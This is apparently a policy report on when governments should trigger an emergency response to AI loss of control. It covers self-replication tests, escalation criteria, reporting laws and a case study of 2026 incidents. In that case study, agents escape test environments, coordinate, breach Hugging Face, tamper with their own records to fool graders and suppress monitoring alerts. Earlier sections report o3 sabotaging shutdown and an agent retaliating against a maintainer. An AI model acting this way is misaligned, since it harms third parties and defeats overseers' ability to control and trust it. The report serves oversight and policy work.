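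Other researchers have tested more of the replication process at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by scientists, cites a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that reports self-replication with no human intervention. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also reports replication in tests, but notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

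Such tests show only whether a model can replicate itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model is inclined to. It gives an AI agent the job of keeping a service running while an automatic process repeatedly scales that service down, and checks whether the agent copies itself to do the job. Such behaviour would be a more direct warning than success on a task that told the model to replicate.

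### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties associated with loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the property fully, and had findings that would hold in real use. No study scored highly on the last criterion. The two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results, and the reviewers classed the evidence on it as "speculative". The literature as a whole may be weaker still, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null results.

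How often models resist shutdown in a test can depend on how clearly they are instructed. Palisade Research, whose work Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, tested whether models would let their test environment shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models did this less often but did not stop. Unclear instructions probably explain some of the original result, but they explain the remaining sabotage less well.

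Weak evidence that a model is dangerous also doesn't show that it is safe. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and stress that this rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The systems they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Releasing a model onto the internet to find out whether it can spread would be irresponsible, so laboratory tests might never produce strong evidence of this ability, even in a model that has it.

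A government that waited for a real case would also lose much of its lead time. Suppose an escaped system doubled its number of copies every day. If the alarm and the response together took three days, officials would have eight copies to find. After ten days there would be more than 1,000, and the same response might be hopeless. An emergency plan has its best chance during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period when a capable system has escaped but has not yet established backup copies.

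Daily doubling may be unrealistic for the largest models because they need so much specialised hardware. Their copies would also be easier to find. Smaller models could spread to more computers, but each would probably do less damage. Gruetzemacher warns that a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents could still be difficult to eradicate.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that governments should keep investing in better tests rather than dismiss the risk or react with alarm. Laboratory results also justify inexpensive preparations, such as keeping good logs, rehearsing the response to an escape and planning how cloud providers would report one, but they are not enough to justify shutting down networks.

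### A threshold for replication

For an actual escape, the threshold could be one confirmed case, as it is for smallpox. The trigger could be defined as an AI system installing and running a copy of itself on a computer without the owner's permission. That would work better than counting copies, which would cause constant false alarms because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when demand rises.

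Basing the rule on the owner's permission, rather than the developer's, also makes it workable for models with public weights. Investigators would first have to isolate the affected machines and search for more copies, whether the system spread on its own initiative or because a person told it to. They may need days to find out which. These are Class 0 measures, so taking them by mistake would do little harm. Copies that reappeared after removal, or turned up in several organisations, would be a reason to consider Class 1.

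This trigger would still miss some kinds of lost control. A system could do great damage without copying itself, for instance by misusing access that its operators had given it. Gruetzemacher also describes "slow capture", in which institutions depend on AI for years until people no longer have the skills or authority to overrule it. No single event marks when that becomes an emergency.

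## Observed incidents: criteria for international escalation

A plan based on observed incidents responds to something an AI system has already done, or nearly done, in the world. Most AI failures are small, so the plan's main difficulty is identifying the few that call for several governments to act together. In April 2026, Francesca Gomez and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society proposed a procedure for doing this in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

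### Eight criteria and three outcomes

An assessor follows a flowchart of eight criteria in order, stopping at the first one that determines whether to escalate the case to an international response, raise an alert or discard it. A national regulator may still act on a discarded case.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
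| 2 | Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Does one of three emergency conditions apply? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 of five? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has harm spread across borders, or is it about to? | Escalate or alert, depending on what containment needs |
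| 7 | Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could recur elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

Gomez and colleagues chose these criteria from 27 candidates. They left out whether anyone intended the harm, because an assessor can rarely know that at the start.

The third criterion is a pre-harm trigger and works much like WHO's rule for smallpox. Any one of these conditions is enough to escalate a case:

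- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help people do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of AI agents.

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in such cases there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer might discover that thieves have copied a model, but not what they do with it next. The last two conditions also apply when the facts are uncertain, because only confirmation can rule them out.

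Under the fifth criterion, assessors separately rate ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, on a scale from negligible (level 1) to catastrophic (level 5). Level 3 means significant harm that requires intervention, and level 4 means serious harm that may last.

For the seventh criterion, assessors consider whether people can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the damage to society. At each stage, D is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. Assessors begin with the highest value of D that fits the evidence and lower it as they learn more, because governments could permanently lose options if an incident is rated too low at the start. In the flowchart, any value above 0 counts as irreversible. Almost every serious incident would meet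 that test, so in practice the criterion depends on whether the damage affects other countries.

### One incident, step by step

In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, an open-source library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an AI agent that called itself "MJ Rathbun". The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post alleging bias and "gatekeeping". The person running the agent and the model behind it both remained unknown. Gomez and colleagues used the incident as their loss-of-control case, and it went through all eight criteria:

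1. The agent had acted autonomously, so AI clearly helped to cause the incident.
2. The system was in scope.
3. No emergency condition applied, because the agent had stayed within its computing environment and the developer could still intervene.
4. There was no earlier pattern of similar incidents.
5. The post harmed one person's reputation, which the assessors rated at level 2 or 3.
6. The harm was not spreading across borders.
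7. Some of the harm was irreversible, but it did not affect other countries.
8. Agents that retaliate against human overseers could do severe harm if the behaviour became common, so the case ended in an alert.

An alert seems about right for one hostile blog post, but two of the answers are doubtful. The third criterion requires a *confirmed* ability to intervene. It is hard to see who could have confirmed this when nobody knew which developer's model was involved, and an assessor who took the wording literally would have escalated the case. The eighth criterion covers disasters that someone narrowly averted, but nobody averted anything here, and the severe harm was a guess about what other agents might do later. The assessors got a sensible result by reading both criteria loosely, but officials in different countries, working under pressure, might read them differently.

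If many agents had started attacking maintainers, the cases would have been combined under the fourth criterion, and the total harm would probably have reached level 4. An agent that used cyberattacks against individuals might have met the third criterion.

### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents. They escalated five, raised an alert for two and discarded three.

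| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Level 4 harm to critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | Combined harm at level 4 or 5 |
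| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Harm at level 4 or 5 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Serious near miss |
| An AI agent attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Behaviour that could be severe at scale |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli forces reportedly use AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
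| OpenAI does not report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The ricin case did not meet the first criterion. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat made arrests in November 2025 and seized chemicals for making the poison. The suspect was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. Any such evidence would be in chat records that only Indian investigators and OpenAI could see. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped, that alone would have been enough for the case to be escalated at once under the third criterion.

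Discarding the case also fits poorly with the framework's own rules, under which assessors with low confidence about AI's role should keep the case open while they look for evidence. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. These cases clearly do, because otherwise an assessor could drop a possible mass-casualty plot just because the police had not finished searching a phone.

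In the test, the military incident was discarded because it was military, which contradicts the written criteria, as they exclude no field of use. The incident would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest that such cases could at least be referred to another body and kept on record.

The test is more useful for finding unclear rules than for measuring how often the framework is right. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and there is no independent list of incidents that should have led to escalation. The five escalations are also not all separate, since the planted disinformation was part of the Russian campaign.

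### Why escalation rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues found four design patterns that cause escalation rules to miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. This fails when the first organisation to notice a danger cannot see its consequences, as when model weights are stolen.

Judging each incident separately can understate the combined harm. In January 2026, thousands of Grok users created sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3 on the severity scale. The paper rates the combined harm at level 4 or 5 in one passage but at level 3 in its detailed results, where the case escalates only because the harm had crossed borders. This inconsistency is understandable because the scale has no good measure of distress or humiliation and gives no extra weight to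 harm to children.

Rules also fail when they use legal terms that nobody can check quickly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. To use this as a trigger, officials would first have to list those obligations, decide what would breach each one and work out how a breach would appear in a developer's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on real incidents.

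The fourth pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This condition has no clear beginning or end. Under the sixth criterion it would justify escalation every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. Banks handle fraud, which is also continuous, by tracking its usual level and reacting when losses exceed a set tolerance. If regulators treated 0.07% as normal and set the tolerance at one and a half times that rate, escalation would begin at about 840,000 users.

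Gomez and colleagues divide an escalation system into data, definitions and triggers to explain these patterns. A trigger can work only if somebody has defined what it measures and somebody collects the data. A tolerance for psychological harm so far lacks both. OpenAI counts users who show signs of particular conditions, while Anthropic has counted conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, so a regulator could not apply one threshold to both. A tolerance also needs continuous monitoring, but both companies have published only occasional snapshots.

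Some of the missing data is spread across several companies, and pooling it would help. But in the Russian campaign, three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, so a government with perfect reports from every developer would still have missed the connection between them. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found it.

Better definitions and data will take years, so Gomez and colleagues suggest interim triggers based on what developers can already observe, such as a model's behaviour. This is sensible, but it leaves the first decision to developers, who have the least incentive to report.

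### What the law counts as an incident

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers four cases:

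- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

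Only the deception case requires no harm. It creates a legal duty to report one of the signs of lost control. It does not cover deception of the developer during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and somebody still has to judge how much the deception raises the risk.

The framework proposed by Gomez and colleagues would escalate an uncontained theft of a powerful model as soon as the developer discovered it. But California's definition applies only once the theft has led to death or injury, which the developer might never learn about.

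### Adding incidents together

Both laws define incidents as single events. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, has a rule for related incidents. A firm must report an incident as "major" if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as affecting more than 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours or causing more than €100,000 in losses. Every month, firms must check whether smaller incidents that occurred within six months and share an apparent root cause would together pass those thresholds. If so, they count as one major incident.

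Suppose the same faulty software interrupts a bank's payments in January, March and May. Each outage lasts ten hours and affects 40,000 different clients, so none of them passes either threshold. Together they last 30 hours and affect 120,000 clients, so combined they pass both.

The fourth criterion in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* adapts this idea but uses shorter periods. Assessors combine incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they occur within about 30 days. The period is about 60 days for incidents involving similar uses or groups of victims, and about 90 days when different models behave in the same harmful way. The three bank outages would stay separate under the 30-day rule.

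Analysts linked the incidents in the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, so even DORA's six months could be too short. A better rule would let assessors reopen old cases whenever new evidence connects them. DORA also has the advantage that a bank can compare its own outages. This is difficult to copy for AI, because finding the same failure in several companies' models requires a central body with access to all their reports.

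### Reporting deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for the companies that sign it, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines by law.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
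| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU Code allows more time for other serious incidents. It has no separate channel for reporting near misses. Regulators may learn of them only from a four-weekly update on an unresolved incident or from a final report up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

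These differences in deadlines matter when harm accumulates quickly. At the peak rate in the Grok case, users would have made about 160,000 images in 24 hours and 2.4 million in 15 days. Deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or decides that it qualifies, so the real delay can be much longer than the deadline.

### Events that weaken a safety claim

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. This is a safety case arguing that the system does not pose a threat to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

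Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Such a person then uses the model to break into a hospital's test server and tells the hospital how. Nobody is harmed, so the event would not meet the EU's and California's harm-based definitions. Ortega would have the developer report it within a day because it contradicts the claim.

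The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the system and the developer's records, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega models these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where officials also investigate near misses.

This definition largely solves the problem of waiting for harm, and it gives the company a specific statement to check instead of a legal phrase to interpret. But the company writes that statement itself, and if its claims are narrow or vague, it will rarely have to report anything. The agency would therefore need to review each case before release. "Any event" is also a very low threshold, acceptable for a confidential report but far too low for a shutdown. The proposal covers only systems in public use, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for systems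 they use internally.

### Harm without a known cause

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly.

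Many participants thought the US could not currently respond adequately to such an attack. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents in the scenario had already spread so widely. Participants wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis. The exercise shows that much would depend on how long it took to identify a real attacker, though it cannot show how long that would be.

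The developer of the AI system is unknown in more than a third of recent recorded incidents, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. This is a problem for any plan whose first criterion is whether AI was involved. Older emergency rules avoid it. Countries must notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak before they know its cause, and banks must report a major failure under DORA even if they don't know who caused it.

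The best argument for using observed incidents as a trigger is that people outside the AI companies can often see the harm. The Grok images appeared publicly on X, and security researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes. Neither discovery required a developer to admit anything. Espionage is harder for outsiders to see because the attacker tries to leave no visible damage. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings, and outside researchers could not verify Anthropic's main claims.

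Even visible harm can take a long time to reach the people who need to know. The OECD's automated monitor of news reports takes one to four days to process an event, and most entries in the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, appear weeks or months afterwards. Both depend heavily on the media and are biased towards reports in English. Gomez and colleagues describe two conventional cyberattacks that show why delay matters. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, and their altered software reached roughly 18,000 organisations. NotPetya struck its victims almost simultaneously, leaving hardly any time to react, and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

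The first victims of an incident get no lead time. The trigger can still protect later victims if the harm spreads slowly enough, and responding to a near miss can protect people before anyone is harmed. To gain time, officials could respond before they know the cause, starting immediately with measures that suit any attacker, such as isolating infected computers, preserving evidence and warning other countries. Retaliating against a foreign state or ordering a company to withdraw its model should wait until investigators know who or what was responsible.

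## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the triggers

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on real computer systems without permission, mostly while developers or outside evaluators were training or testing them. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments with no direct internet access. Some agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contains a timeline that starts long before the attack.

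On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a server meant only to supply them with software. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on that server and getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop.

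The server failed under the agents' heavy use on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were working together.

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and mentions a report to law enforcement, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for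 a week*, the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI had identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after its staff first saw them.

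Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, a scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also appeared on 26 August. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, but the version of their report on Redwood Research's site gives a starting date of 26 June. Neither period includes May, so the account of the earliest warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

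### The other three cases

On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

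Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches that had occurred during outside evaluations. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

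The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own test runs from 25 to 28 July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The first of these runs began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

| Case | First observer | Time until a government knew | Harm | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, though OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs | At most 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | Stolen credentials, data and code | No, according to California's emergency office |
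| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | Access to non-public data | Probably not under California's law |
| Outside evaluations | Developers were the first to disclose | Up to four months for Anthropic's earliest case, unless it gave private notice | At Anthropic, three organisations breached | Probably not under California's law |
| UK institute's runs | The institute, a government body | No outside report needed | 19 unsanctioned actions | California's duty covers developers, not government testers |

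The word "probably" marks an inference from the wording of the law. Only the Hugging Face entry rests on a statement by an official.

### Why reporting laws did not clearly apply

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under the state's AI law, SB 53. One of its deputy directors told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered mandatory disclosure under existing laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

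Most clauses of California's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. One clause instead covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI found that agents had tried to trick the automatic grader, in some cases by tampering with their own records, but it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Lawyers could dispute whether fooling a grader counts as deceiving the developer. The state would still have to show that the deception was evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

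Even if the law had applied, its usefulness would have depended on when the 15-day reporting period began. If it began on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had gone public. If it began with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. The state would have learned of the problem in time to prevent anything only if the 15 days had started with the sighting in May.

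Checks before release would not have helped much either. In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, and DW reports that the government had the launch of GPT-5.6 delayed. A version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack with reduced safeguards. But the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Such a summary might have revealed that the model existed, but not that its agents had escaped.

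### Applying the five trigger variables

The dates of the Hugging Face incident are on record, mostly from OpenAI. No government was using any of these plans to monitor OpenAI, so any claim about whether a given trigger would have fired is an inference.

| Trigger variable | Would it have fired? | When | Lead time before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very likely at 10²⁴ FLOP, uncertain at 10²⁶ | Before or during training | Probably weeks or months |
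| AI research speedup | No known reading | None | None |
| Capability tests | Only for a different model | 7 August | None |
| Signs of lost control | Yes, at level 3 of the IST scale | 5 July at the latest | 6 days |
| Observed incidents | Yes, once the victim reported | By 16 July | None |

**Training compute.** OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not give its training compute. The model almost certainly exceeded the 10²⁴ cap in *Taking control*, since even GPT-4 did. That cap would have barred OpenAI from training it. With a reporting rule, a regulator would have known about the model even though it was internal and no release review would have covered it. Neither rule would have identified it as more dangerous than the other large models of the time.

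**AI research speedup.** OpenAI did not announce its research intern until September, and the announcement gave no speedup figure. Even a high speedup figure in June would have been only indirect evidence. It might have suggested that cyber abilities were about to improve, but not that agents could escape through a software server.

**Capability tests.** On 7 August, 27 days after the break-in began, OpenAI first said that a model might have reached its highest cybersecurity level. The model was Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in the break-in, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Relying on test results has a deeper problem, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of the ability that the threshold concerns, before anyone had a final score. Developers therefore need to choose the containment for a test based on what the model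 might be able to do, using forecasts and results from earlier models.

**Signs of lost control.** This trigger performs best. The events of late May fit level 1 or 2 of the IST scale, depending on whether reaching real websites from a training run counts as real use. By 5 July, agents had repeatedly obtained access beyond their limits, and their methods had become more sophisticated, which meets the criteria for level 3. The theft of data from Hugging Face then raised the case to level 4. Anyone grading these events before 16 July would have needed OpenAI's internal records.

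The incident probably would not have met the narrower trigger, which requires one confirmed case of autonomous replication. OpenAI describes agents taking over other people's computers, but not a model copying itself onto them. A trigger for agents needs to cover unauthorised control of outside systems as well as copying.

The criteria from Gomez and colleagues give different results on different dates. On 16 July nobody knew which model was responsible, so no developer could confirm that it could shut the agents down. Under a literal reading of the criteria, that is enough for full international escalation. After 20 July OpenAI could stop the evaluations, and an assessor would have considered the severity of the harm and its spread across borders. An alert to other countries would then have been reasonable.

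Under Ortega's proposal, any event that weakens a developer's safety claim is an incident, so the trigger could have fired much earlier. OpenAI's tests relied on the claim that agents without internet permission could not reach the internet. Its staff saw evidence against that claim around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. However, the reporting duty would have to cover internal models to catch a case like this.

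### Alerts without a rule for stopping

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and noticed others but failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, reached people who correctly identified the evaluation involved, but no rule required them to stop it.

OpenAI is now writing such rules. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another organisation's security. Automatic monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

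The alarm and the response together (A + R) should take about an hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, A + R would have been far smaller than L. But this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, and it assumes that the monitors keep working. In early October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A plan that depends on these monitors should also raise the alarm if they suddenly stop reporting.

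### What victims, developers and government testers noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days because it was already using AI models to sort through its security data. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of days. Other victims may not have the skill or hardware to run such a model themselves.

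Hugging Face could see the damage but not its source, while OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour but did not know they had hit Hugging Face. The two companies held this evidence separately from 16 to 20 July. An agency that received confidential reports from both might have matched them sooner, though OpenAI would first have had to report its security breach of 5 July.

The Medicare case shows how much longer discovery can take when the victim does not raise the alarm. OpenAI learned of the access in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later. Most of the delay therefore came before any reporting deadline could have started. Even a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have left the government uninformed for at least 47 days. Searching old records for unauthorised access would have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

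Developers seem to search harder for problems after another company admits one. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating from April. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the first disclosure prompted the second. If so, one early public report can bring other incidents to light, a benefit that plans focused on a single emergency tend to leave out.

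The UK institute ran the tests itself, so it did not depend on a developer to learn what had happened. This is an advantage of government testing, but it also means the government can cause incidents. A public body that tests dangerous agents needs the same containment and stopping rules as a company, and its test team needs to report to someone outside the team.

### How much the test setups explain

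Several of the breaches that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed came from one contractor's faulty test setup. Critics argue that these cases are weaker evidence about the models than the headlines suggested. They are right about how to count the breaches, because one mistake that exposes real systems to agents from several companies is closer to one failure than to several independent ones. When an agent attacks a real company because its testers pointed it at the wrong target, the attack is not evidence that the agent can escape from a sound test environment.

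The objection is much weaker for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI ran that environment itself, and the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw after staff had closed an earlier route. According to Dubach, OpenAI has also described incidents involving the UK institute and Irregular, an AI security company, as separate.

Even so, the setup made the Hugging Face attack more likely. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so apparently impossible problems were leading agents to look for another way. OpenAI also found in later tests that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Customers using the public product therefore faced a much lower risk than the evaluation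 results alone would suggest.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepts that the setup was to blame but draws a harsher conclusion. In the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety. Both arguments concern responsibility, but an emergency plan should still require stopping the agents and warning the victim at once when a misconfigured test breaks into a company. The extent to which the model caused the break-in matters mainly for deciding whether other developers also have to act.

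### Inquiries since July

Officials began demanding answers within weeks. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the security of its testing environments. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

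California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, according to a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. OpenAI counted the 80 incidents itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But if both numbers are right, about two-thirds of the known incidents had not been made public, and the well-known ones may not be typical.

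OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. When the state filed its case, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

METR wants future investigators to have much more access than its own staff had in August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly. This order suits an emergency because officials need to know within hours whether the agents are still running, but can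 wait months to learn why they misbehaved.

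## Which triggers governments can see for themselves

Governments can partly track training compute and observed incidents, the first and last variables in the sequence, without a developer's help. The three variables in between reveal more about a particular system, but developers hold nearly all the data on them. In the table, "only with access" marks a figure that a government can check only after a developer grants it access.

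| Trigger variable | Who holds the data | Readable without the developer? | Lead time | How it can mislead | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer, with traces at chip sellers, cloud companies and power suppliers | Partly: a site's capacity, not its use | Weeks to months | Split runs, more efficient training | False alarm |
| AI research speedup | Developer | Only with access | Months at twofold, weeks at tenfold | Choice of baseline, share credited to AI | Missed alarm |
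| Capability tests | Developer and the testers it admits | Only with access, unless the weights are public | Up to months, if testing comes before use | Scoring rules, models that hold back | Missed alarm |
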